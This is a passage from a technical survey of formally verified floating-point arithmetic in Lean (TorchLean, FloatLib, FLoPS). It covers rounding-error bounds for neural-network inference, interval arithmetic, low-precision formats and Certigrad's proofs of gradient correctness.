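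All this describes the code of May 2026. In the November version, TorchLean takes its binary32 arithmetic from FloatLib and offers Lean's built-in `Float32` as the alternative. The command in the README's first example uses `Float32` unless the user adds an option to select FloatLib's arithmetic.

### FloatLib's exact intermediate results

FloatLib does the same as IEEE32Exec, but for a family of formats instead of one. A user describes a binary format by its number of exponent bits and fraction bits, its exponent offset (the bias) and its rules for special values. Binary32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. A user could instead choose 8 and 15, which gives a 24-bit format with 16 bits of precision, and the same definitions and theorems would apply.

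Each operation has a reference definition, written for clarity. It first decodes the stored words. A finite word becomes a number of the form

$$(-1)^s\, m\, 2^q$$

with $m$ a natural number, $q$ an integer and $s$ the sign. The definition then computes the sum, difference or product exactly, rounds once, and packs the answer into a word. It handles infinities and NaNs separately. IEEE 754 also asks for flags that record events such as overflow or an inexact result. On a processor these are part of a hidden state, but FloatLib has versions of the operations that return the flags as data along with the answer, so theorems can mention them.

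FloatLib's finite arithmetic bridge links these definitions to the grid. Write $\operatorname{val}$ for the real number that a word represents. If $x$, $y$ and their computed sum are all finite, then

$$\operatorname{val}(x\oplus y)=R\big(\operatorname{val}(x)+\operatorname{val}(y)\big).$$

George and colleagues prove it for every format that follows the IEEE conventions for bias and special values, whether or not the standard lists that format. The proof compares two ways of making the same rounding decision. The encoded result may be a normal number, a subnormal number, or a number that rounds up to the next exponent. In each case, the integer quotient and remainder give the same nearest-even choice as $R$.

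The condition on the sum is essential here too, because FloatLib's $\operatorname{val}$ maps infinities and NaNs to zero. Without the condition, the theorem would imply that an overflowing sum rounds to 0.

Similar theorems cover subtraction, multiplication, division by a nonzero number and square roots. Together with the half-gap inequality, each gives an error bound for a single operation. The theorems for directed rounding require less because they treat results as bounds on the extended real line, which includes $\pm\infty$, so an upper bound that overflows to $+\infty$ is still true. A verifier that rounds outward doesn't have to rule out overflow in advance, because its bounds stay true even if overflow makes them useless.

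The bridge also checks the reference definitions by comparing them with an independent account of rounding. It can't check the definitions for NaNs, flags or the sign of zero, because those definitions have no real-number counterpart. Confidence in those cases comes from comparing FloatLib's outputs with those of other implementations.

### One rounding or two

Many processors offer a fused multiply-add, which computes $ax+b$ with a single rounding at the end. Separate multiplication and addition round twice. The real-number formula is the same, and in the 24-bit format the difference is easy to see by hand. Take

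$$a=1+2^{-9},\qquad x=1-2^{-9},\qquad b=-1 .$$

The format represents all three exactly, and the exact product is

$$ax=1-2^{-18}.$$

Just below 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are $2^{-16}$ apart. The product is $2^{-18}$ below 1, a quarter of that gap, so a separate multiplication rounds it to 1, and adding $b = -1$ gives 0. The fused operation adds $b$ to the exact product and gives $-2^{-18}$, which the format can represent.

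| | After multiplying | After adding $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate operations | $1$ (rounded) | $0$ |
| Fused multiply-add | $1-2^{-18}$ (kept exact) | $-2^{-18}$ |

Both operations stay within their error bounds. The multiplication is off by $2^{-18}$, within its limit of $2^{-17}$ (half the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers), and the subtraction is exact. But the error in the product is as large as the correct final answer and cancels it, so the computed result is zero.

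George and colleagues prove in Lean that the fused result is always within half a gap of the exact value $z=ax+b$, provided that the inputs and the result are finite:

$$\big|\operatorname{val}(\operatorname{fma}(a,x,b))-z\big|\le\tfrac12\,2^{c(z)} .$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $2^{-34}$, and the error from the separate operations is 65,536 times as large. The theorem also doesn't require the product itself to be finite. In binary32, for instance, computing $2^{64}\times2^{64}-2^{127}$ with separate operations overflows, while the fused operation returns $2^{127}$.

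Fusing matters for neural networks because a dot product is a long series of multiplications and additions. TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics* lists fusing and the order of summation among the choices that affect the result. The bridge theorem can cover the fused or the unfused program, but it has to be applied to the one that will run, because a proof about separate operations doesn't transfer to a compiler's fused version.

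### Exact subtraction of nearby numbers

People often blame subtraction when nearly equal numbers cancel and the answer is poor. A classic result, Sterbenz's lemma, puts the blame elsewhere. If $u$ and $v$ are positive floating-point numbers with

$$u\le 2v\quad\text{and}\quad v\le 2u,$$

then computing $u-v$ involves no rounding error at all. In the 24-bit example, the final step $1-1$ was exact. The error had already entered in the multiplication, and subtracting only exposed it.

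FloatLib proves the lemma for stored words, including those for very small numbers. Every finite number in a format is a whole multiple of the smallest gap, $2^{e_{\min}}$, so $u-v$ is too. If the difference is small, it is representable because the format contains every such multiple in that range. For larger differences, the proof uses the version of the lemma for a format with the same precision and no smallest exponent, then carries the result back to the original format. The difference can't be larger than both inputs, so it can't overflow. The theorem therefore doesn't need to assume that the result is finite, unlike the bridge.

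Gradual underflow is needed to ensure that subtracting two unequal numbers never gives 0. In binary32, for example, $u=1.5\times2^{-126}$ and $v=2^{-126}$ are normal numbers, but their difference, $2^{-127}$, is subnormal. Some machines replace subnormal results with zero for speed, so they would return 0 for $u-v$. A program that checks $u\ne v$ before dividing by $u-v$ could then still divide by zero.

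### Fast routines with the same answers

Exact intermediate results are good for proofs and bad for speed. To add $2^{100}$ and $2^{-100}$ exactly, a program has to build a whole number about 200 bits long, only to round nearly all of it away. FloatLib therefore has faster routines, each of which comes with a proof that it computes the same function as the reference definition. Without the cost estimates, the Lean structure that holds such a routine is very short:

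```lean
structure Certified (spec : α) where
  run : α
  run_eq_spec : run = spec
```

Here `spec` is the reference operation, `run` is the fast one, and the last line proves that they are equal as functions. Their results therefore match bit for bit on every input, including infinities and NaNs, and any theorem about the reference operation also applies to the fast one. A planner chooses among the available routines by estimated running time. Nobody has proved the estimates accurate, but a bad estimate can only make the program slower.

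For 8-bit formats, the fast routine can be a lookup table with one entry for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs. FloatLib includes a proof that each entry equals the reference result. Larger formats need algorithms that compute the result, and these mostly save time by discarding low bits early, which is difficult to do without changing how the result rounds.

Suppose a routine has to round $41/16=2.5625$ to the nearest whole number, which is 3. In binary, 41 is 101001. If the routine first drops the last two bits, it is left with 1010, or 10 in decimal, and has to round $10/4=2.5$. This looks like a tie, so rounding to even gives 2, which is wrong. Setting the lowest remaining bit to 1 whenever any dropped bit was 1 fixes the error. The routine then has 1011, or 11 in decimal, and rounds $11/4=2.75$ to 3.

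George and colleagues prove that this trick always gives the correct answer if it leaves at least two of the bits that rounding will remove. If fewer remain, the added 1 can overwrite the bit that decides whether the number is above or below the halfway point. For example, dropping one bit from 5 before rounding $5/4$ leaves $3/2$, which rounds to 2 instead of 1. While testing FloatLib, they found an error of this kind in SoftPosit, an existing C library. One operation did not keep a record of the dropped bits, so it treated a value as a tie when it was not one.

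For IEEE-style formats with more than 64 fraction bits and at most 128 bits in all, FloatLib has a division routine that works by guessing and checking. A standard long-division algorithm proposes a quotient $q$ and remainder $r$ for a scaled numerator $N$ and divisor $d$. The routine accepts them only if

$$qd+r=N\quad\text{and}\quad r<d .$$

Only one pair of natural numbers can satisfy both conditions, so the long-division algorithm doesn't need a proof. If the check fails, a slower algorithm with its own correctness proof takes over. Certificate checking for neural networks uses the same idea on a larger scale.

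These proofs compare Lean functions with each other, so anyone who runs the compiled library still has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime. FloatLib can also use the processor's floating-point instructions, which are faster than the proved software routines. No equality proof covers these instructions, so FloatLib puts them in a separate module with "Unchecked" in its name.

### Lean's own floating-point numbers

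The TorchLean paper calls Lean's built-in `Float` and `Float32` opaque to the kernel. This was correct when George and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, and the Lean Language Reference at the time described the types the same way. In a February 2025 discussion on Lean's chat forum, Mario Carneiro said that one could prove that NaN is unequal to itself, as IEEE 754 requires, only with `native_decide`, a command that runs the program and trusts the result (Aniva and Carneiro, 2025).

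This changed on 10 August 2026, when Lean 4.33.0 introduced logical models of `Float` and `Float32`, according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference (*Lean 4.33.0*, 2026). Both types are now wrappers around these models, and arithmetic, comparison and conversion follow them. The statement that $0.1+0.2$ differs from $0.3$ in 64-bit arithmetic now has a one-word proof that the kernel checks by calculation. LeanSearch reproduces documentation for older versions, in which addition does not reduce in the kernel.

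The FloatLib paper cites the models as part of Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, but that release only extended them. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the release added conversions from integers and named constants for NaN and infinity, and connected the conversions between `Float` and fixed-width signed integers to the model.

Lean models `Float32` as a 32-bit word in which all NaNs must have the same bit pattern. Most operations unpack the word, do the arithmetic and pack the result again, according to Lean's *Init.Data.Float.Model.Float32*. Allowing only one NaN removes the differences between platforms that arise when a program adds two NaNs. Lean's logical equality compares bit patterns, so NaN equals itself and $0.0$ differs from $-0.0$. The programming operator `==` follows IEEE 754 and gives the opposite answer in both cases, so the two equalities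 are not interchangeable in a theorem.

Lean's developers don't intend the models, which contain no theory of rounding error, to be a floating-point library. In the documentation, they ask anyone who wants such a theory to build it separately and connect it to the models. FloatLib has begun to do so. Its September paper describes proved links for whole-number constants, for addition and subtraction of finite inputs, and for square roots. The addition link lets users turn a theorem about FloatLib's addition into one about `x + y` in an ordinary Lean program. The paper lists no link for multiplication, although Lean has a model for it. So in September, the links did not cover dot products of built-in numbers, and every score in the digits classifier is a dot product.

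Several things are still matters of trust:

- A compiled program doesn't run the model. According to the Lean Language Reference, the compiler replaces it with native code, as it did before the change. Lean's developers compared the model with the native implementation on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a standard test suite, but testing is not proof.
- Some operations have no model. The trigonometric functions are still opaque to the kernel.
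- Code in other languages that a Lean program calls must not change the processor's floating-point settings, such as its rounding mode.

The models let Lean prove what `x + y` should be, but anyone who runs the program must still assume that the processor returns that result.

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. Lean 4.34.0, released in 2026, fixed three that allowed a proof of "False", from which any statement follows, including any claim about a network. Two were in the kernel and one was in the runtime beneath it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them using the company's internal AI models. Exploiting any of them requires input built for the purpose, so they are no reason to doubt FloatLib's theorems. They matter more to someone who accepts a proof from a stranger, a risk similar to that of backdoored networks that fool a verifier. A second, independent proof checker helps, but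 it can miss false proofs too. One called nanoda rejected the exploits of one kernel bug but accepted a false proof based on the other.

### FloatSpec and FLoPS

Two other Lean libraries cover some of the same material. FloatSpec, from the Beneficial AI Foundation, brings Flocq's theory and models of IEEE arithmetic to Lean, and proves links between its 64-bit operations and Lean's new model. In the version that George and colleagues compared with FloatLib, FloatSpec's exact operations can run, but those that round are definitions for use only in proofs. It is therefore more like FP32 than IEEE32Exec.

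FLoPS, by Tung-Che Chang, Sehyeok Park, Jay Lim and Santosh Nagarakatte, covers the small floating-point formats that the IEEE working group P3109 is designing for machine learning. Its arithmetic is executable, and it includes proofs that addition, multiplication, division and fused multiply-add return the correctly rounded result. FloatLib also covers P3109 but follows a later draft of the working group's report.

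FLoPS goes further than FloatLib on stochastic rounding, which some low-precision systems use in training. This method rounds up or down at random. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, 0.25 becomes 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.25. Implementations have a limited number of random bits, so the average can be slightly off. FLoPS has formulas for this bias and bounds on the typical error of a sum. FloatLib only proves that the result is on the rounding grid, which would also be true if the generator always rounded up.

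FLoPS also examines how familiar numerical methods behave in these formats, where a result that is too large may become the largest finite number instead of infinity. It gives conditions under which a standard technique for recovering the exact rounding error of an addition still works. A bound used in another technique can fail when the format has only one bit of precision.

### Exponentials and hyperbolic tangents

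IEEE 754 specifies the result of an addition, multiplication, division or square root to the last bit. It mostly leaves out functions such as $\exp$, $\log$ and $\tanh$, which come from each system's mathematical library, so two machines can follow the standard and still compute different values for $\tanh(0.3)$. Neural networks routinely use these functions in softmax and in many activation functions.

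The standard is cautious because it can be hard to tell which way to round. To round a number correctly, a program has to determine which side of a halfway point it lies on. Suppose that a program keeps four decimal digits and has narrowed a value down to between 1.234499 and 1.234501. The halfway point, 1.2345, is inside that range, so the program needs more digits to choose between 1.234 and 1.235. In the worst case, it may need far more precision than the format has. This problem, called the table-maker's dilemma, doesn't arise for basic arithmetic, where comparing whole numbers always determines which way to round.

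In FP32, George and colleagues avoid the problem by defining $\tanh(x)$ as the real hyperbolic tangent, rounded. This is convenient for proofs but doesn't provide a way to compute the value. IEEE32Exec has to produce a 32-bit word, so it uses fixed approximations for $\exp$, $\log$ and the hyperbolic functions. These make runs reproducible, but the results need not be correctly rounded. For functions IEEE32Exec lacks, the May code may call Lean's built-in 64-bit version and round the answer to 32 bits, which requires an assumption about outside code. TorchLean can also call Arb, an external library for rigorous numerical bounds, to get an interval that contains the true value. Lean doesn't verify Arb's calculation, so the interval's correctness is also an assumption.

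FloatLib completely solves the rounding problem for posits, an alternative to the IEEE formats that gives the most precision to numbers near 1. To round $\exp(q)$, it compares the value with a rational threshold $t$. It computes an interval with rational endpoints that contains $\exp(q)$, and if $t$ lies inside, it computes a narrower one.

This search could go on forever if $\exp(q)$ were exactly equal to $t$. The intervals

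$$[\,1-2^{-k},\;1+2^{-k}\,],$$

for example, close in on 1 but never exclude it. However, $\exp(q)$ is irrational for every rational $q$ other than 0, so it can't equal a rational threshold. FloatLib handles $\exp(0)=1$ separately, and George and colleagues prove that the search ends with the right answer in all other cases. Logarithms work in the same way, and other comparison proofs cover the trigonometric and hyperbolic functions.

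For binary formats, including binary32, FloatLib offers much less. Its optional routines for these functions compute fixed approximations, as IEEE32Exec does. The equality proofs show that a fast routine matches the reference approximation, which may differ from the correctly rounded value. FloatLib does have proved intervals for $\exp$ and $\log$ of rational numbers, which a verifier can use as bounds.

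The activation function affects how much of a network the proofs about single operations cover. A ReLU network needs only additions, multiplications and maxima, and TorchLean's theorem connects the bit-level and rounded-real versions of all three on finite executions. The theorem does not include $\tanh$, so a network that uses it would need a proved or assumed error bound for the particular $\tanh$ routine that runs. A different library or graphics card may need a different bound.

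## Proofs about rounding error in a whole network

The half-gap bound covers a single operation with exact inputs. Inside a network, nearly every operation receives inputs that already contain errors. A bound on the output therefore has to account for how much each operation enlarges those errors and how much rounding error it adds.

### One rule for each operation

In the May 2026 TorchLean paper, George and colleagues compare two runs of the same graph, one over the real numbers and one in the rounded-real model. If $\hat x$ is the rounded value and $x$ the real one, they write

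$$\hat x\approx_{\varepsilon}x\quad\text{for}\quad|\hat x-x|\le\varepsilon .$$

Each operation comes with a lemma that turns error limits for its inputs into an error limit for its output. Ordinary algebra gives limits of the following kind, to which one adds the operation's own rounding:

| Operation | Error inherited from the inputs |
|---|---|
| $x+y$ | $\varepsilon_x+\varepsilon_y$ |
| $xy$ | $\lvert x\rvert\,\varepsilon_y+\lvert y\rvert\,\varepsilon_x+\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$ |
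| $\max(0,x)$ | $\varepsilon_x$ |
| $e^x$ | $e^{x+\varepsilon_x}\,\varepsilon_x$ |
| $x/y$ | $(\varepsilon_x+\lvert x/y\rvert\,\varepsilon_y)\,/\,(\lvert y\rvert-\varepsilon_y)$, if $\lvert y\rvert>\varepsilon_y$ |

The condition on division is essential because the error has no bound if the denominator might be zero. According to TorchLean's *Runtime Approximation*, a guide chapter on the May code, the division lemma needs a lower bound on the denominator. The alternative is a guarded division that avoids values near zero. Square roots and logarithms need similar protection.

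The earlier one-neuron network, $\max(0,\,3x-0.25)$ at $x=0.1$, shows the rules at work. Storing 0.1 in binary32 moves it by at most half a gap, which is $2^{-28}$ or about $3.7\times10^{-9}$. Multiplying by 3 triples that limit and adds half a gap near 0.3, and so on:

| Entry | Error limit | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0=x$ | $3.7\times10^{-9}$ | $1.5\times10^{-9}$ |
| $v_1=3v_0$ | $2.6\times10^{-8}$ | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ |
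| $v_2=v_1-0.25$ | $2.8\times10^{-8}$ | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| $v_3=\max(0,v_2)$ | $2.8\times10^{-8}$ | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ |

The limit is a little over twice the actual error, partly because the general rule allows half a gap of rounding error for the subtraction, which is exact by Sterbenz's lemma.

The same argument works for any graph, because each entry uses only earlier ones. If all the earlier entries are within their limits, the next operation's lemma gives a limit for the next entry, and so on to the output. In the May code, a single theorem, `FwdGraph.eval_approx`, proved this for graphs in which every operation had a lemma. Convolution had one, but softmax over several scores did not. TorchLean's *Axis Softmax Bounds* warns that the operation named "softmax" in this part of the code was the one-input function $e^x/(e^x+1)$, and leaves the true softmax for later.

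TorchLean also has tolerances that grow with the size of the value, because a fixed error limit $\varepsilon$ isn't always sensible. Near zero, $10^{-6}$ may be a large error. Near a billion, neighbouring binary32 numbers are 64 apart, so no theorem could bound the rounding error by $10^{-6}$.

A similar theorem bounds the difference between the gradient computed by the backward sweep and the result of the same sweep in exact arithmetic. Backward sweeps contain many long sums, so the user has to supply an error bound for the addition that accumulates them. A separate proof addresses whether the exact sweep returns the true derivative.

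### A dot product with 784 terms

An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so each score in a linear classifier is a dot product with $n=784$ terms, plus an offset that we ignore here. If nothing overflows or underflows, each binary32 operation returns the exact result multiplied by some $1+\delta$, where $|\delta|$ is at most the unit roundoff $u=2^{-24}$.

Each product $w_ix_i$ goes through one multiplication and at most 783 additions. In the computed score it therefore carries at most 784 factors of this kind, which combine into a single factor $1+\theta_i$. Since $(1+u)(1-u)<1$ and $(1-u)^n\ge1-nu$,

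$$(1+u)^n\le\frac{1}{(1-u)^n}\le\frac{1}{1-nu},\qquad\text{so}\qquad|\theta_i|\le\frac{nu}{1-nu}.$$

Adding up the terms gives a bound on the difference between the computed score $\hat s$ and the exact score $s$:

$$|\hat s-s|\;\le\;\frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_{i=1}^{784}|w_ix_i|\;\approx\;4.67\times10^{-5}\sum_{i=1}^{784}|w_ix_i| .$$

Suppose the sum of absolute products is 10 for each of two classes. Each score can then be off by $4.67\times10^{-4}$, and the errors may have opposite signs, so one class's lead over the other can change by about $9.35\times10^{-4}$. If the lead in real arithmetic is larger than that, the binary32 program picks the same class. If it is smaller, the real-number proof doesn't establish which class the program picks. A robustness theorem needs the lead to exceed the error bound for every image in its region, so the bound has to use the largest sum of absolute products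 that any of those images can produce.

TorchLean's margin lemmas make the same comparison. In an example from its guide, a classifier has a proved margin of 0.05 and each of two scores may be off by 0.01, so a margin of at least 0.03 remains. The near ties that Jia and Rinard exploited had margins below $10^{-6}$, and subtracting the possible errors in the same way would leave no margin.

The bound holds for every order of summation, so it applies even when the graphics card determines the order. If the order is known, the bound can be smaller. For example, if the program adds the products in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, ten rounds of addition are enough. Each product then goes through at most 11 roundings, and the bound falls to about $6.6\times10^{-7}$ times the sum, roughly 71 times smaller.

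### Approximation, stored parameters and execution

Some networks have to approximate a known function, such as the solution of a differential equation. By the classical universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to within any positive tolerance at every point. George and colleagues prove a version for ReLU networks over the real numbers.

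A binary32 network differs from that ideal network in its weights, which have to fit into 32 bits, and in its arithmetic. Let $f$ be the target function, $N(x;\theta)$ the ideal network, $\hat\theta$ the stored weights and $N_{32}$ the binary32 run. Then

$$|f(x)-N_{32}(x)|\le\underbrace{|f(x)-N(x;\theta)|}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{|N(x;\theta)-N(x;\hat\theta)|}_{\text{stored parameters}}+\underbrace{|N(x;\hat\theta)-N_{32}(x)|}_{\text{execution}} .$$

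TorchLean's theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer assumes a bound on each of these terms and adds the bounds. It requires a finite execution for every admissible input, because an output of infinity or NaN is not within any finite distance of a real number. Rounding the input to binary32 adds further error, which the user can bound separately or include in the execution term.

Reducing the approximation error can increase the execution error, because a closer approximation usually needs more neurons and therefore longer sums. So, unlike the real-number theorem, the decomposition doesn't guarantee that the total error can be made arbitrarily small.

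A digit classifier has no target formula, so only the stored parameters and the execution contribute error. The parameter term is zero if the theorem is about the stored weights themselves, but it matters when someone compresses a network after analysing it. In the 784-term example, rounding every weight to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 bits of precision, can move a score by $2^{-8}\times10$, or about 0.039. That is 84 times the limit for the binary32 execution.

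### Intervals with outward rounding

Instead of deriving an error limit in advance, a program can carry an interval for each value and round its ends outward. The rules for addition and multiplication are

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[\operatorname{down}(a+c),\;\operatorname{up}(b+d)],$$

$$[a,b]\cdot[c,d]=[\operatorname{down}(\min P),\;\operatorname{up}(\max P)],\qquad P=\{ac,\,ad,\,bc,\,bd\}.$$

Multiplication needs all four products because a negative factor swaps the ends.

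The May version of TorchLean builds these intervals from its bit-level binary32 numbers. George and colleagues prove that, for core arithmetic operations, the computed interval contains the exact result for all inputs in the given intervals. They also prove that an interval evaluator for small ReLU networks is sound. TorchLean may have to widen the result when dividing by an interval that contains zero, because dividing by $+0$ and by $-0$ gives opposite infinities.

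Does such an interval also contain the output that the network itself computes in binary32? It does if the verifier performs the same operations, in the same order and format. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and for every real number $t$,

$$\operatorname{down}(t)\le R(t)\le\operatorname{up}(t),$$

where $R$ rounds to nearest. The network's rounded result therefore stays between the ends at each step.

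The argument fails if the verifier adds terms in a different order from the network. Suppose the network computes $(2^{24}+1)+1$ and gets $2^{24}$. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets the interval $[2^{24}+2,\;2^{24}+2]$. This interval contains the real sum but excludes the network's answer. Extra precision can cause the same problem. The library *Conservative interval arithmetic in Lean* uses 64-bit significands and always rounds conservatively, so its intervals can be far narrower than a binary32 rounding error.

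If a verifier's bounds cover only real arithmetic, widening them by a limit on the network's rounding error makes them cover rounded arithmetic too. TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness*, another guide chapter on the May code, lists such a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks. The theorem states that a box containing the real outputs, once widened, also contains the outputs of the rounded-real model. That model assumes all values stay finite, so overflow needs a separate argument.

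### Networks with exact intervals

Interval arithmetic also loses information for reasons unrelated to rounding. *Transformer Components*, from the Lean numerical bounds library LeanCert, gives the example of subtracting a mean. If $x$ lies in $[0.9,1.1]$ and is its own mean, the difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats $x$ and its mean as unrelated and returns $[-0.2,0.2]$.

Some networks avoid this loss entirely. As George and colleagues describe it, *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a target function whose values have been rounded to the format, some floating-point network computes the function and lets interval arithmetic return the exact smallest and largest outputs on every input box. If the target function is a classifier whose scores have a safe margin throughout a region, interval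 arithmetic can prove the full margin for the network.

George and colleagues prove a weaker result in TorchLean, but it applies to networks people already have. For supported operations and small networks, they prove that intervals contain the outputs, though the intervals may be wide. TorchLean can express the exact-range property in Lean, but they don't claim that it holds for arbitrary networks. Hwang and colleagues show that a suitable network exists, which is little evidence about the networks that training finds. Their result does show that rounding itself doesn't make precise interval proofs impossible.

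### Rounding proofs in the November 2026 code

Writing an error proof for every operation by hand is slow. The November code uses a FloatLib tactic called `roundoff`, according to the TorchLean README. A tactic is a program that constructs a Lean proof, which the kernel then checks. This one reads an operation's Lean code and proves a bound on its rounding error for every IEEE format. The bound can be absolute, or it can have the mixed form

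$$|\hat x-x|\le a|x|+b .$$

For one binary32 multiplication without overflow, $a=2^{-24}$ and $b=2^{-150}$ are enough. The constant $b$ covers results near zero.

TorchLean registers its tensors with the tactic, so the tactic can also analyse tensor entries, repeated sums and general operators of any shape. An automatic check fails if a public operator isn't registered, or if the tactic does worse on an operator than a stored baseline. The check protects against regressions, but it doesn't require the tactic to find a tight bound, or any bound, for every operator.

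The November code also has a rounding theorem for the softmax inside FlashAttention, a method for computing attention without storing the full table of scores. The stable softmax formula subtracts the largest score first, but FlashAttention reads the scores in pieces and doesn't know the largest one in advance. It uses an "online" softmax that keeps the largest score so far, $m$, a running denominator, $\ell$, and a running weighted sum of the values, $o$. When a new score $s$ arrives with value $v$, the updates are

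$$m'=\max(m,s),\qquad \ell'=e^{m-m'}\ell+e^{s-m'},\qquad o'=e^{m-m'}o+e^{s-m'}v ,$$

and the final answer is $o/\ell$. If the scores are 1 and then 3, the program starts with $m=1$, $\ell=1$ and $o=v_1$. The second score replaces the maximum, so

$$\ell=e^{-2}+1,\qquad o=e^{-2}v_1+v_2 .$$

Starting with the maximum of 3 would give the same numbers over the reals. In floating-point arithmetic, each new maximum causes another rescaling, which has its own rounding errors. Scores in increasing order cause a rescaling at every step. TorchLean's theorem that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention is about specifications and doesn't address these errors.

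The new theorem bounds them in every IEEE format and treats the scores and values as inputs. The scores are dot products, so their errors need a separate bound. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, each softmax weight changes by a factor between $e^{-2\varepsilon}$ and $e^{2\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the change is at most about 2%.

A further theorem covers a whole transformer block of the "pre-normalization" type, which computes

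$$h=x+\operatorname{Attention}(\operatorname{Norm}(x)),\qquad y=h+\operatorname{MLP}(\operatorname{Norm}(h)) .$$

Here $\operatorname{Norm}$ rescales a vector to a standard size and $\operatorname{MLP}$ is a small network of ordinary layers. The theorem holds for any arithmetic whose errors satisfy a set of assumptions called the error contract. It also assumes bounds on the weights and on the values each stage would produce in exact arithmetic.

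A proof needs these sizes because rounding error can depend on them, as in multiplication, where the error in $xy$ depends on $|x|$ and $|y|$. Someone has to supply bounds on the sizes for the region of interest, and loose bounds make the rounding bound loose too. A language model stacks many blocks, so a bound for the whole model has to account for how each block's error propagates through all the later ones. On a graphics card, LibTorch does the arithmetic outside the Lean proofs, so applying the theorem there requires assuming that LibTorch satisfies the contract.

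### Depth and low precision

Suppose every input to a linear layer may be off by $\varepsilon$. An output can inherit an error of up to $K\varepsilon$, where $K$ is the largest row sum of absolute weights,

$$K=\max_i\sum_j|W_{ij}| .$$

If each layer's weights can multiply an error by at most $K$, then $L$ layers can multiply an early error by up to $K^L$, since ReLU doesn't enlarge errors. With $K=2$, an error of $2^{-24}$ could reach 1 after 24 layers. If $K$ is at most 1, early errors don't grow and new ones add up. Actual errors usually grow more slowly than the bound because weights have mixed signs and errors partly cancel, but a worst-case proof can't assume this cancellation.

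Allowing for rounding barely changed the share of digit images that Murray's certifier could certify, but it cut the share of CIFAR-10 images by more than half. These bounds are therefore still useful for some networks of moderate size.

For transformers, one can also try to predict rounding error instead of bounding it. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* gives each layer a risk score that accounts for how later layers carry errors forward. On GPT-2, the score correlated positively with the mismatch from a 32-bit reference in all 18 runs, and in 17 of them it did better than a version that ignores error propagation. Using the score to choose which layers to stabilise cut the worst mismatch to 0.00314, compared with 0.00849 for random choices with the same budget. However, the final mismatch barely changed (0.001243 against 0.001284), and the score's rank correlation with the layers' measured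 influence averaged only 0.362. The score is a reasonable way to look for fragile layers, but it doesn't provide the guaranteed error bound that a robustness proof needs.

Low precision is harder on worst-case bounds than depth. For the 784-term dot product, with every operation in the same format, the formula gives:

| Format | Unit roundoff $u$ | Error limit, as a share of $\sum\lvert w_ix_i\rvert$ |
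|---|---|---|
| Binary32 | $2^{-24}$ | 0.0047% |
| Binary16 | $2^{-11}$ | 62% |
| Bfloat16 | $2^{-8}$ | none, because $nu>1$ |

The bound has to cover rounding errors that aren't independent. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, their total would typically grow with $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, making it about 28 times smaller here. But a bfloat16 program that adds 784 ones from left to right gets stuck at 256. Just above 256, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart, so $256+1$ is a tie and rounds back to 256. Every later addition also gives 256, so the program returns 256 instead of 784, an error of 67%.

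A wider accumulator solves most of this problem. The product of two bfloat16 numbers has at most 16 significant bits, so binary32 can hold it exactly if it is in range. Adding the products in binary32 brings the error bound back to about 0.0047% of the sum of the products' absolute values, and rounding the result to bfloat16 for storage adds an error of at most 0.39% of the result.

FloatLib has proofs for even wider accumulators. Posits, the alternative number format, use an accumulator called a quire, with $16n$ bits for $n$-bit posits. In the FloatLib paper, George and colleagues prove that a quire adds fewer than $2^{31}$ products of ordinary posits without rounding, in any order. Only the final conversion back to a posit rounds. FloatLib also covers MX, a family of formats in which 32 small numbers share a scale, and computes a 32-term MX dot product with a single binary32 rounding.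 A 784-term sum needs 25 such blocks, so adding the block results can still introduce rounding error.

Outward rounding is not always possible in MX's 4-bit and 6-bit formats, because they have no infinity to serve as an upper bound for a result beyond the largest number. FloatLib's theorems about directed addition, subtraction and multiplication in these formats therefore require the exact result to lie within the finite range.

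## Proofs that backpropagation computes the derivative

Rounding bounds compare a program with the same formula in exact arithmetic, so they cannot detect an error in the formula itself. Such errors are easy to make in gradients. Training with a faulty gradient may still make slow progress, and if it stalls, the cause could equally be noisy data, a poor model or a bad learning rate. A proof that the gradient is correct rules out one possible cause.

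### Certigrad

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, built a training system called Certigrad in an early version of Lean and proved its gradients correct. They introduce the method with softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, a smooth relative of ReLU. Suppose a programmer believes that its derivative is $1/(1+e^x)$ and tries to prove this. Lean applies the usual differentiation rules and leaves the programmer with the goal

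$$\frac{1}{1+e^x}=\frac{e^x}{1+e^x},$$

which is false for every $x$ except 0. The right-hand side is the correct derivative, so the failed proof also shows how to fix the program.

Certigrad works with graphs in which some entries are random draws. The loss is an average over those draws, and its gradient is easy to get wrong. Take a normally distributed $z$ with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and let the cost be $z^2$. The average cost is $\theta^2+1$, so the gradient should be $2\theta$. But once a program has drawn $z$, the value is a constant, so differentiating $z^2$ with respect to $\theta$ gives 0. One remedy is to draw $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and set $z=\theta+\epsilon$. The derivative of $(\theta+\epsilon)^2$ is $2(\theta+\epsilon)$, which averages to $2\theta$. Certigrad can rewrite a graph in this way, and Selsam and colleagues proved that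 the rewriting is sound.

Their main theorem covers any graph $g$ built from Certigrad's operations:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{bprop}(g,\theta,X)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cost}(g,X)\big].$$

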